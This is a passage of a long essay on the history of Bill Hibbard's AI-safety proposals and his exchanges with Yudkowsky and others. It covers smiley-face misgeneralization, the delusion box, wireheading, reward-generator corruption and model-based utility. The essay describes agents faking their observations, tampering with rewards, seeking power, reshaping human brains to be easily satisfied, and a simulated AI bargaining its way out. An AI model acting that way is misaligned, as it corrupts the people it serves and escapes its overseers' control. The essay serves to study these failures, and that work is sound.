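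Yudkowsky said that the story "might or might not be fact", and a note in the published chapter warns that it may be apocryphal, which it very probably is. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under clouds. The closest real project dates from the early 1960s, when Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall wrote a program to find tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and their group was already processing images in a way that removes overall brightness. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky that, at a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, he had suggested that a tank-detecting network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Over the following decades, people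 seem to have started retelling his suggestion as something that had actually happened.

Milder failures of this kind do happen. The same article describes a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a program trained on one collection of photographs to recognize cars scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. Another program identified horses partly by the copyright watermark on the pictures. Both programs did worse on unfamiliar pictures, but the car recognizer had still learned something about cars.

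That is mildly encouraging for Hibbard, but a machine that only sorts photographs encounters strange cases by accident, whereas one that acts on its own classifications will look for them if it gains by finding them. Suppose a recognizer gives a real smile 1 point and a smiley only 0.001, because it classifies the smiley as almost certainly not a real smile. If the machine can make a billion smileys from the matter in one human body and adds up the points, the smileys earn a million points, compared with 1 for a real smile.

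### A machine that could rule the galaxy

On 5 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to correct three things in the chapter. It went straight from Hibbard's words to the Army's neural network, though he had never proposed using one like it. It also ignored his 2004 and 2005 papers, and it assumed an absurdly bad version of his idea. Hibbard wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recognizer of faces, voices and body language that was more accurate than any human and would "certainly not be fooled" by pictures of smileys.

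Yudkowsky took this to mean that the superintelligence would realize what its makers had meant. "The AI *is* the code," he replied the next day, meaning that no separate mind reviews the program and rejects it if it does the wrong thing. This point is important, but it does not quite answer Hibbard's claim that engineers would have an excellent recognizer before they switched the machine on. The trouble with that claim is Hibbard's word "accurate". Engineers have to measure accuracy on some collection of cases, and a recognizer that beats people on all of them may still give any answer for an object that nobody thought to include.

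Yudkowsky also explained why training would not fix the mistake. While the AI is young, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the programmers' frowns count for very little against a vast number of smileys. He overlooked the obvious remedy of showing the young AI a drawing of a smiley and saying no, though a teacher can do this only for cases she has thought of.

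Hibbard's complaint about neural networks annoyed Yudkowsky more. Yudkowsky said the problem affects supervised learning in general, meaning any learning from examples that people have labeled, and that Hibbard had not produced an algorithm that avoids it. He wrote that if critics always had to assume some better implementation, he could claim that Friendly AI requires only a computer program and treat the choice of program as a detail. He would have preferred to criticize AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, because it is precise enough that Hutter could not appeal to a better implementation, but explaining it would have taken too much space.

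On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but not friendliness. Hibbard thought the tank network was unintelligent. In the smiley story, he said, the machine was intelligent enough to take over the galaxy, but one part of it was too stupid to recognize a human.

Hibbard also listed six conditions for a fair test. The machine should recognize people and their emotions as well as any human, and keep relearning how. It should model every person, what makes each of them happy in the long run, and how they affect one another. It should also follow his rules for combining many people's happiness, such as averaging and counting the dead as maximally unhappy. Hibbard wrote that if Yudkowsky could defeat only a weaker design, he would have shown only that his argument needed a weak one.

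Yudkowsky called the list "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", which was rude but partly justified. The rules for combining happiness do nothing to stop a machine that counts a smiley as a happy person. If it kills everyone and makes 1,000 smileys for each person killed, scoring each smiley's happiness at 10 and each dead person's at -10, the average is 9.98. Requiring the machine to recognize people as well as a human does would prevent this, but the dispute was about whether a designer could meet that requirement.

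In the same message Hibbard repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he was still not sure it had to fail. He suggested that a superintelligence might see that people would be happier if they could take on new physical forms and still count as human, and might then rewrite its own recognizer. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was imagining himself in the machine's place. Yudkowsky was right, because a fixed recognizer that does not count the new forms as human will score a world full of them as having no happy people.

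### Pleasure centers

While waiting for Yudkowsky to answer, Hibbard had his exchange with Robin Lee Powell about pleasure centers. Powell thought a machine could meet all six conditions and still leave those centers permanently switched on. When Hibbard appealed to long-term life satisfaction, Powell replied that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

Hibbard also asked in return why the machine would do something that Powell could plainly see people would not want. He argued that the machine would be as good as Powell at recognizing happiness and at modeling what makes people happy.

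Powell answered that he, unlike the machine, cared about what people say they want. He said he had a complex moral system, while Hibbard's machine was rewarded for only one thing. Hibbard was open to giving the machine other social motives too, and mentioned human ones such as gratitude, guilt and shame. But he wrote that as he got older, he saw the most moral parts of himself and others as coming from concern for other people's happiness.

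Powell had found a weakness in Hibbard's question, because understanding what people want does not guarantee acting in their interest. A con man, for example, may understand what a widow wants better than her children do and use that understanding to take her house.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky sent his main argument on 12 June. He granted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling human, and wrote that an ordinary neural network could too. A computer can tell two pictures apart just by checking whether their strings of ones and zeros are the same. Classifying pictures, he argued, is different, because nothing in a picture labels it as a good example of anything. He illustrated this by reversing the tank story. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and the network had learned to find tanks, they would have thought the network just as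 stupid.

He then made up some data. A young AI learns from 15 labeled items, 3 of them smiles, then grows into a superintelligence and encounters 18 new items. The table sorts his items by kind and adds two rules the AI might have learned.

| Kind of item | Among the 15 labeled | Label | Among the 18 new | Rule A: smiling humans | Rule B: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3 | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
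| Dogs | 6 | No | 3 | No | No |
| Cats | 3 | No | 3 | No | No |
| Boats | 2 | No | 2 | No | No |
| Cars | 1 | No | 0 | – | – |
| Galaxies | 0 | – | 3 | No | No |
| Nanofactories | 0 | – | 2 | No | No |
| Smileys | 0 | – | 3 | No | Yes |

Both rules classify all 15 labeled items correctly. They also give the same answer for 15 of the 18 new items and differ only on the three smileys, so the AI finds 2 smiles under rule A and 5 under rule B. In total, 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways of sorting the new items are consistent with the labels, because each new item could be a yes or a no.

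Neither set of items favors the sorting that the programmers want. The AI's choice depends on how it generalizes, and Yudkowsky wrote that more computing power would not fix this. The programmers would have to understand how the AI had sorted the first 15 items, since its method might be very different from theirs. He thought the 2004 design, which rewards the machine's definition of happiness when people agree with it, had the same problem. The machine would need a concept of agreement, and tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might fit it.

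The example shows that the labels fit more than one rule, but not that a real learner would choose rule B. A toddler who has seen three smiling people faces the same ambiguity but rarely ends up with a strange idea of smiling, presumably because her brain works much like her parents' brains. A designer would need some reason to expect a machine to generalize the way people do. Hibbard hadn't given such a reason, though Yudkowsky had no proof that a machine would generalize differently.

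### Learning the consensus

In his last message to Yudkowsky, on 15 June, Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn the human consensus on how to classify things if its reward depends on people agreeing with its classifications. People rely on shared classifications all the time and would not understand one another without them. The machine could not match everybody on unclear cases, but people are practically unanimous that a molecular smiley is not a human. Hibbard also accepted Yudkowsky's correction that it was better to write that a machine "classifies in the same way humans do" than that it "recognizes" accurately.

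This is a much better argument than the one about ruling the galaxy, because it includes a source for the missing information. In the example above, the AI could ask somebody about the first smiley, and a single "no" would eliminate rule B. For this to work, the AI has to ask before it acts and be able to tell a person answering from a speaker chirping. Hibbard did not directly address the speakers.

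Hibbard spent more of the message on reinforcement learning, which he described as a way of stating a problem that many algorithms can solve, including undiscovered ones. Evolution fits the description, since survival reinforces mutations, and so does science, since successful predictions reinforce theories. Yudkowsky therefore could not refute him by attacking one algorithm. Hibbard added that if Yudkowsky really thought reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, then a machine based on it would be no threat and its friendliness would not matter.

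Yudkowsky had already addressed that last point. He expected Hibbard to count whatever else intelligence required as reinforcement learning, so a machine that Hibbard would call a reinforcement learner might be dangerous after all.

A definition broad enough to cover both evolution and science is also almost useless for predicting how a particular machine will generalize. Evolution is an awkward example for Hibbard because it rewarded our ancestors for having children but produced people who use contraception.

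Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was about the strongest claim anyone could make. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article, but that there was no chance of that happening.

His public *Reply to AIRisk* was less conciliatory. It pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish smileys from human faces, and said Yudkowsky's assumptions were contradictory and showed a "preference for drama over reason". Yet on the same page it praised reinforcement learning for separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separate, a machine can pursue a ridiculous motive by brilliant means without contradiction.

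### *Magical Categories*

Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008, and Yudkowsky (2007) also put it on his own website. The chapter kept the smileys. As he had promised, Yudkowsky added a note that described the 2004 design and linked to both Hibbard's reply and his own.

That August, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the blog post *Magical Categories*, which tells the tank story in full. The title is his term for simple words that designers expect to specify all the behavior they want from an AI. He compared this to training a network on won and lost games of chess and expecting it to produce "winning" moves.

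The post generalizes the argument about the 15 items. A 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images. A concept divides these images into those that belong and those that don't, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of the number of images. A learner with no preference among concepts would have to see every image with its label before it knew which concept its teachers meant. All practical learning depends on preferring some concepts to others, and the AI's preferences might differ from ours.

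He thought Hibbard had made two mistakes that come naturally to people. One is to underestimate how complicated a concept is when it depends on what we value. An example is the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. An AI that had seen every living and dead person in ancient Greece could not work out from them whether ending it was murder, because the Greeks had no such patients and their labels "living" and "dead" did not reflect anyone's thoughts about such cases. This example is harder for Hibbard to answer than the smileys, because people disagreed bitterly about Schiavo and a machine that looked for a consensus would not have found one.

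The other mistake is to assume that any intelligent mind would reject the options we reject. Yudkowsky argued that the difference between a smiley and a smile was obvious to Hibbard because Hibbard knew what he wanted the AI to do. Someone sorting paintings might say just as confidently that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky also replaced the smiley at one point with "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face", which restores most of what the example lost when he dropped the mannequins.

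He then supposed that Hibbard had succeeded, and that the AI and Hibbard would agree on which human expressions were smiles. As with the mannequins, the AI would seem to work until it was powerful. Then it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies.

The post covers the 2004 design in only two sentences, with the prediction that the AI would mass-produce objects that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. It links to the June emails with a note that readers "already got the important parts", although they had not seen Hibbard's best argument, which was about consensus.

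### Was the quotation fair?

Hibbard would have liked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky replied that no paragraph in it would make sense to a newcomer, and that an author cannot stop people from quoting what he has published. He said he would not enjoy seeing *Creating Friendly AI* used as an example of what not to do, but that this would be legitimate as long as the critic made clear that Yudkowsky had moved on. That standard seems reasonable, and the note in the chapter met it. Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for offering the note.

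On 6 June, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had picked him out because the passage came from "a peer-reviewed AI journal", but he was wrong about the source. The book's editors wanted him to name people who held the views he attacked, and he thought it unfair to hold emails written in half an hour to the standard of a journal paper. In the 2008 post, he repeated the claim about peer review as evidence that he was not attacking a straw man.

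*Computer Graphics* was a quarterly from ACM SIGGRAPH, a society for computer graphics, and Hibbard's piece opens, "This column is about machine intelligence rather than visualization." He ran the column himself. In his last column, *Goodbye*, Hibbard (2003) thanked three people for editorial support, mentioned the guests he had invited to write, and counted the February 2001 piece among his own columns, but did not mention referees. The journal's name may have caused the confusion, because ACM SIGGRAPH's *Master Collection*, a list of the society's publications, includes a series of conference proceedings also called *Computer Graphics*. Hibbard did not correct the mistake in June 2006, when he called the piece "my 2001 paper".

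Hibbard's three-page magazine column had almost certainly not been peer reviewed, so Yudkowsky should, by his own standard, have treated it more gently. But he was right that the idea was not a straw man, because Hibbard had also put it in a book and then in a draft law.

The post is also less fair to Hibbard than the chapter because it omits his proposal that machines learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values, which the 2006 draft included. Without it, the machine seems to care only about the faces in front of it. Neither version included the next lines of the column, which warn against reducing a machine's values to a single number. Restoring these passages would not have fixed the design, since a machine with the wrong idea of happiness would predict the wrong thing, but readers would have seen that Hibbard had thought about how a machine might go wrong.

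### Three ways to fail

Much of the confusion in these exchanges arose because both men discussed three different failures as if they were one.

A machine can learn the wrong category, as in the tank story and the examples of the smileys and chirping speakers. Yudkowsky's 15 items and his count of possible concepts are arguments about this failure only. Hibbard's observation that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face does not address it, but his proposal to learn from people's agreement does, as long as people can see the doubtful cases and answer freely.

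A machine can also understand the right category without being motivated by it. Suppose engineers hard-wire a recognizer that happens to count smileys as happy, and the machine later reads everything people have written about happiness. It will then know that nobody calls a smiley happy, and it could explain its designers' mistake, but its reward would still come from the old recognizer. Hibbard's machine that rules the galaxy is intelligent enough to fail this way. Yudkowsky's remark that the AI is the code applies here, as does Powell's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it. The 2004 design offers some protection, because its recognizer keeps learning and whatever it learns changes the reward. Yudkowsky gave Hibbard no credit for this when he said that the old and new designs did not differ in any way that mattered.

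Finally, a machine can have the right category and care about it, but take the easy route of changing people to fit it. Powell's pleasure centers and the wired faces, which really are human and smiling, are crude cases. Better training examples don't help, because the machine has not misclassified anything. Hibbard's appeal to life satisfaction rules out the crude cases but not the subtle ones. For example, a machine could adjust the brain of a man who has always wanted to be a surgeon so that he is sociable, loved, curious, and delighted to spend his life stacking shelves. He would show the signs of a satisfied life that Hibbard had described to Powell, and if the machine asked him whether he was happy, he would honestly say yes. His neighbors, who didn't know about the adjustment, would agree. In 2012 Hibbard decided that this kind of failure had been the real error in his column, although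 the smileys had made it notorious.

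## 2011 to 2014: from happiness reinforcement to utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard gave up his happiness proposal in September 2012. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, a short note on his website, he wrote that the AI "will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. He found this fault in his publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008, and called it one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning. He credited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* with describing that problem. He did not mention that Yudkowsky had given much the same warning on SL4 in June 2004.

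Hibbard added that his admission made the argument about tiny smiling faces moot. This was true of the design he had withdrawn, but the argument was about how a machine learns a category from examples. Any machine that has to identify human beings can get the category wrong, including the one Hibbard proposed next.

### The 2008 social contract

*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, from January 2008, was the last statement of the old view. Hibbard (2008) argued that laws and customs are based on the assumption that people have roughly equal intelligence, similar motives and limited lifespans, and that technology would end all three conditions. The law already treats children and people with severe mental disabilities differently from other adults. He expected a society with a huge range of intelligence to treat ordinary humans differently too.

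His remedy was to require any mind that received much more than normal human intelligence to value, in return, the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He kept his earlier rules of giving extra weight to unhappiness and counting the dead as maximally unhappy. He also kept the idea from the 2006 emails that machines should classify people and their emotions according to the human consensus.

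None of these rules prevents a machine from changing people. Extending the bargain from humans to all minds arguably widened the loophole, because a machine could also build new minds that were easy to satisfy.

### Actions, observations and utility

The later papers use a mathematical setting that Hutter developed. At each time step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o. Everything so far makes up its history, h = (a₁, o₁, ..., aₜ, oₜ). A utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent also has a probability ρ(o | ha) for each observation that might follow if it takes action a after history h. A discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The value of a history is:

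v(h) = u(h) + γ max a∈A v(ha)

v(ha) = ∑ o∈O ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The first line adds the present utility to the discounted value of the best available action. The second averages over what might happen after an action. If γ is 0.9 and an action has an 80% chance of leading to a utility of 1 at the next step, and otherwise leads to nothing, the action adds 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, to the present utility. The agent always takes the action with the highest value.

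In a reinforcement learner, each observation includes a reward, and u(h) is the latest reward. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI is a reinforcement learner that considers every computable environment that fits its history and gives a higher probability to those with shorter programs.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what such agents would do if they could control their own senses. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent programs the box as part of each action, and the box can replace the agent's observations of the world with any others the agent chooses. A crude example is tape over a cleaning robot's dirt sensor.

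They compared four agents. A reinforcement learner would set its reward permanently to 1. An agent that wants to reach a goal quickly would fake the observations that count as success if that was faster than succeeding. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would have the box produce something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it learns most from unexpected observations and would learn little from a signal it wrote itself.

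Ring and Orseau argued for these results but did not always prove them fully. For the reinforcement learner, let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P. Refusing to use it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent earns the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

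This agent can fake the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can still plan. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, and argued that under reasonable conditions the best reinforcement learner would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same argument, that a capable AI would seek enough control over its surroundings to tamper with its reward safely and keep doing so forever. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also concluded that agents like AIXI would seek power over people, and designed a variant that learns not to. They showed that this variant, which consults a human mentor less and less often, earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would.

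Hutter and Dewey worried about more than false observations. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) described Hutter's concern as an agent that corrupts the source of its rewards in the environment. When that source is a person's happiness, corrupting it means changing the person, and all the agent's observations could still be accurate.

Dewey proposed replacing rewards with a pool of possible utility functions. The agent would learn from its observations which functions deserved the most weight. The post *value learners and wireheading* argues that an agent with a starting utility function and rules for updating it can still develop in surprising directions, some of which resemble wireheading.

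### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was a model-based utility function, a score computed from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations or a reward signal. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) began with the example of his own dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he was satisfied because their happiness mattered to him. His satisfaction came from a mental model he had built from observations, not from anything he could see or hear at that moment.

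This corrects his 2003 argument about the happy sound of his wife's voice. A machine that valued the person in its model rather than the sound would recognize a tape recording of her voice as a recording.

The calculation has two steps. The agent first chooses the program that best explains its history:

λ(h) := argmax q∈Q P(h | q) ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. ρ(q) is 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length, so each extra bit halves it. In Hibbard's example, a program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, so it would produce 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. A program ten bits longer that predicted the sequence perfectly would still score lower, because its extra length divides its score by 1,024.

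The chosen program, q₀, has internal states that stand for things the agent may not be able to see. If z is one possible history of those states, the utility of the agent's own history is:

u(h) := ∑ z∈Z P(z | h, q₀) u_q₀(h, z)

The agent scores each way the world might be and weights the scores by their probabilities. Suppose a cleaning robot gives a clean floor 1 and a dirty floor 0. After it vacuums, its model might put the probability that the floor is clean at 95%, for a utility of 0.95. If it tapes over the sensor instead, the sensor reports a clean floor, but the model includes the tape and so treats the report as uninformative. The probability that the floor is clean might then be only 10%, for a utility of 0.1. A reinforcement learner rewarded for the sensor's reports would get full reward for using the tape. The robot avoids this because its utility depends on its actions as well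 as its observations, so it can account for having covered the sensor.

### Two small worlds

Hibbard tested the idea on two invented worlds. One amounts to a hidden switch that keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent guesses the next position and scores 1 when it is right. It can see the switch's position on a display, but it can also control what the display shows.

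An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, which averages 0.875. An agent that always fakes the display has to guess blindly and averages 0.5. The result would be different if the designers had compared the agent's guesses with the display, because it could then make the display match every guess.

| What the agent's guess must match | Average score if it watches | Average score if it always fakes |
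|---|---|---|
| The display | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch in its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent has a reason to look only while looking gives it new information. One look after each reset is enough, and the agent would neither lose nor gain anything by faking the display between resets. Hibbard acknowledged that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing.

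Hibbard's other world shows how designers can refer to something the agent has not yet discovered. The agent sees two on-off signals that usually repeat a seven-step pattern. Two such signals have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the agent infers a hidden third variable. From the start, its utility function was based on matching "the environment variable that is not observed", which the agent can now identify as the third variable. He ran a program that checked 1,458 candidate sets of short rules and found only one that produced the pattern, apart from a version with two inputs swapped.

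He also proved that such an agent would not rewrite its own utility function to delude itself later. The proof assumes that the discount stays constant, that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only for a definite gain. It applies to any utility function, good or bad.

The Singularity Institute took up this approach in its paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. The paper sets aside reinforcement learners because they might wirehead, and instead considers an AI whose utility function values states of affairs, citing Dewey and Hibbard for the idea. But Yampolskiy (2013), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, surveyed the proposed remedies and concluded that wireheading was still unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines.

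In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), Hibbard accepted that his method requires an accurate model of the world, but pointed out that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. His point holds for errors that spoil predictions, but a machine might predict the behavior of people and mannequins perfectly and still count both as people.

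Defining utility on a model of the world also does not fix the error of 2001. If a machine changes people's brains so that they are easily satisfied, its model will correctly show satisfied people.

### Asking people as they are now

Hibbard dealt with that error in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a conference paper from later in 2012. He accepted that people cannot write down their values accurately, and compared the problem to translation. Programs that follow linguists' rules had translated badly, while programs that learn from large samples of real language had done better. He hoped a machine could learn values statistically too.

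This creates what Hibbard called a chicken-and-egg problem, because it takes a powerful AI to learn human values, but a powerful AI is not safe until it has learned them. He divided the work between two agents. The first agent only learns, studying a recorded history of people and their surroundings to find and report the most probable model, including each person's values. The second uses that model to act.

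Hibbard proved that the learning agent would report the model accurately and do nothing else. It evaluates programs only by how well they explain a history that has already happened, which no action can change. But the design relies on many "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" to conduct the recorded conversations with everyone on Earth, so it assumes that people have already made human-level AI safe. The proof also doesn't cover who receives the report, which would contain the detailed knowledge of everyone that Hibbard had considered so dangerous in 2002.

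The acting agent starts with an explicit list of all living humans, D₀. Hibbard saw a problem with scoring a possible future by simulating each person in it and asking her to rate her recent experience from 0 to 1. The agent could raise the ratings by changing the people who gave them, so this method would repeat his old mistake.

He therefore had the agent simulate each person as she is at the start. The simulated person explores an interactive display of the future world and rates it. In his notation, the agent replaces u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) with u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′)), where h_d(z′) is what happens to person d in the future z′. The agent thus evaluates what happens to her by her values in the present state z₀ instead of the values she would have in z′.

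The difference matters for the would-be surgeon whom a machine could adjust to love stacking shelves. The ratings below are invented.

| Future | His rating after living through it | His rating as he is now |
|---|---|---|
| The machine helps him become a surgeon | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The machine adjusts him to love stacking shelves | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The machine will adjust the man if it uses his later ratings. If it uses his present ratings, which he gives before any adjustment, adjusting him lowers its utility by 0.7, no matter how happy he would be afterward.

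The agent combines everyone's ratings like this:

u₀(h′, z′) := ∑ d∈D₀ f(u_d(h₀)(h_d(z′))) / |D₀|

The present judgment is written u_d(h₀) because the agent averages over the present states that fit its history so far. The function f rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones, so the agent gains more by helping people who are badly off. Hibbard did not choose a particular function, but with f(x) = x(3 − x)/2, for example, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about twice as much as raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9.

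The list of people is fixed for the same reason as their values. If newcomers counted, the agent could create people who were easy to please. The design also no longer needs the rule that gives the dead the lowest possible score, because a living person can rate a future in which she has died, and may prefer it to a life in agony.

The design also has a good answer to Yudkowsky's objection that a machine could manufacture agreement with little speakers chirping "yes". The simulated people belong to a time before the agent has acted, so nothing it does later can fake their agreement. But the agent still chooses the future they inspect, and they see only a short interval at a time. They might approve of a future full of pleasant scenery and hidden misery, or one containing messages designed to persuade them.

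In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) named the error "corrupting the reward generator". He called his remedy a three-argument utility function because it evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. The book expands the 2012 paper and connects it to John Rawls's theory of justice.

### Watching a design before building it

Yudkowsky's most serious charge in 2003 was that a flawed machine would seem to work until it was too powerful to stop. *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (Hibbard, 2012) suggested a way to see such a flaw in advance. The learning agent would build a model of the world, and designers would run a proposed AI inside that model. They could then explore the results on a map, with people and objects shown as icons. Hibbard took the idea from Vis5D, a system he had helped create for exploring weather simulations.

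He did not expect the simulation to forecast accurately, only to show the future that the proposed AI predicted would best satisfy its utility function. If designers had tested the 2003 draft regulation this way and seen a planet covered with mannequins, they would have known something was wrong.

Hibbard worried that the simulated AI might discover it was in a simulation and offer to serve the people watching if they let it out. He therefore gave it no utility after a fixed end date, and required the simulation to finish before anyone looked at it. By then the AI would have nothing to gain from making such an offer. He did not claim to have settled the issue completely, and thought the greatest risk came from users who might be tempted to connect the AI to the real world for their own benefit.

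This is probably the most practical of his 2012 proposals, because designers can learn something from an imperfect version. But a simulation can show only what its model represents. If the model leaves out molecular machinery, the simulation cannot show an AI using that machinery to make mannequins. The designers would also need a program that can work out what a superintelligence would do, and building that program would take them most of the way to building a superintelligence.

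### Finding people in the model

Hibbard's method requires the machine to match a designer's description to part of a model it has learned. In his small world, the description "the environment variable that is not observed" fits exactly one variable. He suggested that designers could identify a real person by name and address, a physical description, and pictures and recordings. He assumed that algorithms would do the matching and did not discuss how.

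A program that predicts observations well may have no part that corresponds to a person. It might track molecules, or use patterns that no human would recognize. If the match fails completely, Hibbard expected the agent to fail or keep looking. A slightly wrong match is more dangerous because the agent will act on it, which brings back the problem of the smiling faces.

The 2012 design uses an explicit list of every human alive, so designers do not have to define "human," and the agent can put its questions through the same channels that the surrogates used for real conversations. But the designers would have to list seven billion people, and anyone they left out would have no say. Hibbard also considered updating the list by a consensus of those already on it, which has the same weakness as his 2004 proposal.

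### Should present values bind the future?

If the agent never updated its values, it would always judge the future by the opinions of the people alive when it started running. Children born later would count only as much as those people cared about them. Hibbard thought the agent should relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every time step, but admitted that this could be risky too.

Suppose nearly everyone today would find a world without meat dreary, but their grandchildren would come to prefer it. The machine serves today's ratings and can foresee that an update will make it serve different ones, so it has a reason to stop the grandchildren from developing that preference or to interfere with the update. Hibbard's proof that agents keep their utility functions does not rule this out, because the update is built into the design rather than chosen by the agent.

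Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied how an agent's existing values affect its willingness to learn new ones and its likelihood of manipulating the learning process. He found a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but nobody yet knew how to build general agents with the features this solution requires.

In his 2014 book, Hibbard called the problem an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. He proposed avoiding it with agents that learn a model of their own calculations of value. Such an agent could also judge changes to its hardware. In a February 2015 email, Hibbard (2015) quoted an example from Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, in which an agent's average score rises significantly every time it upgrades its computer. The agent can learn from this pattern that upgrades tend to raise its score.

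Present people might also welcome some changes to their values. A student who takes up philosophy expects to change her mind and may hope to. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), Hibbard called it an interesting question how people would rate futures in which their values had changed. The design reasonably leaves this to the people doing the rating, but they would need to notice the change while exploring the display, and it might be hard to see, for example, that everyone had become slightly more obedient.

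### What Hibbard did not prove

Hibbard showed that two small agents would not delude themselves, but did not prove it for any broad class of agents. He also said he could not prove that the acting agent would avoid all unintended behavior. Looking at a future is different from living in it, and people's preferences are not consistent enough to form a true utility function. Limiting everyone's ratings to the same range treats them as comparable without showing that they are.

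The calculations are finite but far beyond any computer. Hibbard proved that the agent can find the best model by checking every program no longer than a simple table of its past observations. Even a 1,000-bit table would require checking about 10³⁰¹ programs.

He did claim with confidence that the agent would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate that future close to zero, and that it would take no unintended action that a large majority of people abhorred. The extinction claim is stronger, since extinction is permanent and would lower every later score, provided that the machine has correctly identified who counts as human.

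The other claim does not follow from his equations. The agent adds up utility over time, so higher utility later can outweigh a short atrocity. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and one plan gives a utility of 0.8 at every step, for a total of 80. Another plan begins with an act so terrible that the first step scores 0, but every later step scores 0.9. Its total is about 89, so the agent would choose it. To rule this out, a designer would have to forbid such acts directly or have people rate the whole course of events.

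### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of the Singularity Institute, exchanged emails with Hibbard about these questions from April to July 2012. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also learn human values. Muehlhauser replied that a machine able to learn them need not be motivated to act on them. This was an old dispute, but Hibbard was now in a better position because his new design based the machine's utility on the values it learned.

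Muehlhauser's objections to the argument about extinction were harder to answer. Some people think there are fates worse than death, and some philosophers believe it would be better if nobody existed. Designers would still have to tell the machine what a human is. Hibbard answered that he was claiming only that a range of adequate ways of combining people's values would be safe, not that almost any way would be. He conceded that he had no proof and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions.

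He was more troubled by groups of people who want to destroy or subjugate other groups. He suggested "semantic surgery", which would remove such wishes from the values the machine uses without altering the people who hold them. That may well be necessary, but whoever performs it chooses which wishes to remove, and the simple average in Hibbard's equation does not account for that choice.

Politics still worried Hibbard most. He thought a machine was more likely to understand its wealthy owners perfectly and dominate everyone else for their benefit than to misunderstand people and exterminate them. Muehlhauser feared both outcomes and was unsure which problem was harder. He wanted to slow progress toward general AI, perhaps by persuading a few leading researchers or having governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction. Hibbard thought the commercial, military and medical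 incentives were too strong for progress to be slowed. He wanted a popular movement instead, but Muehlhauser doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complicated.

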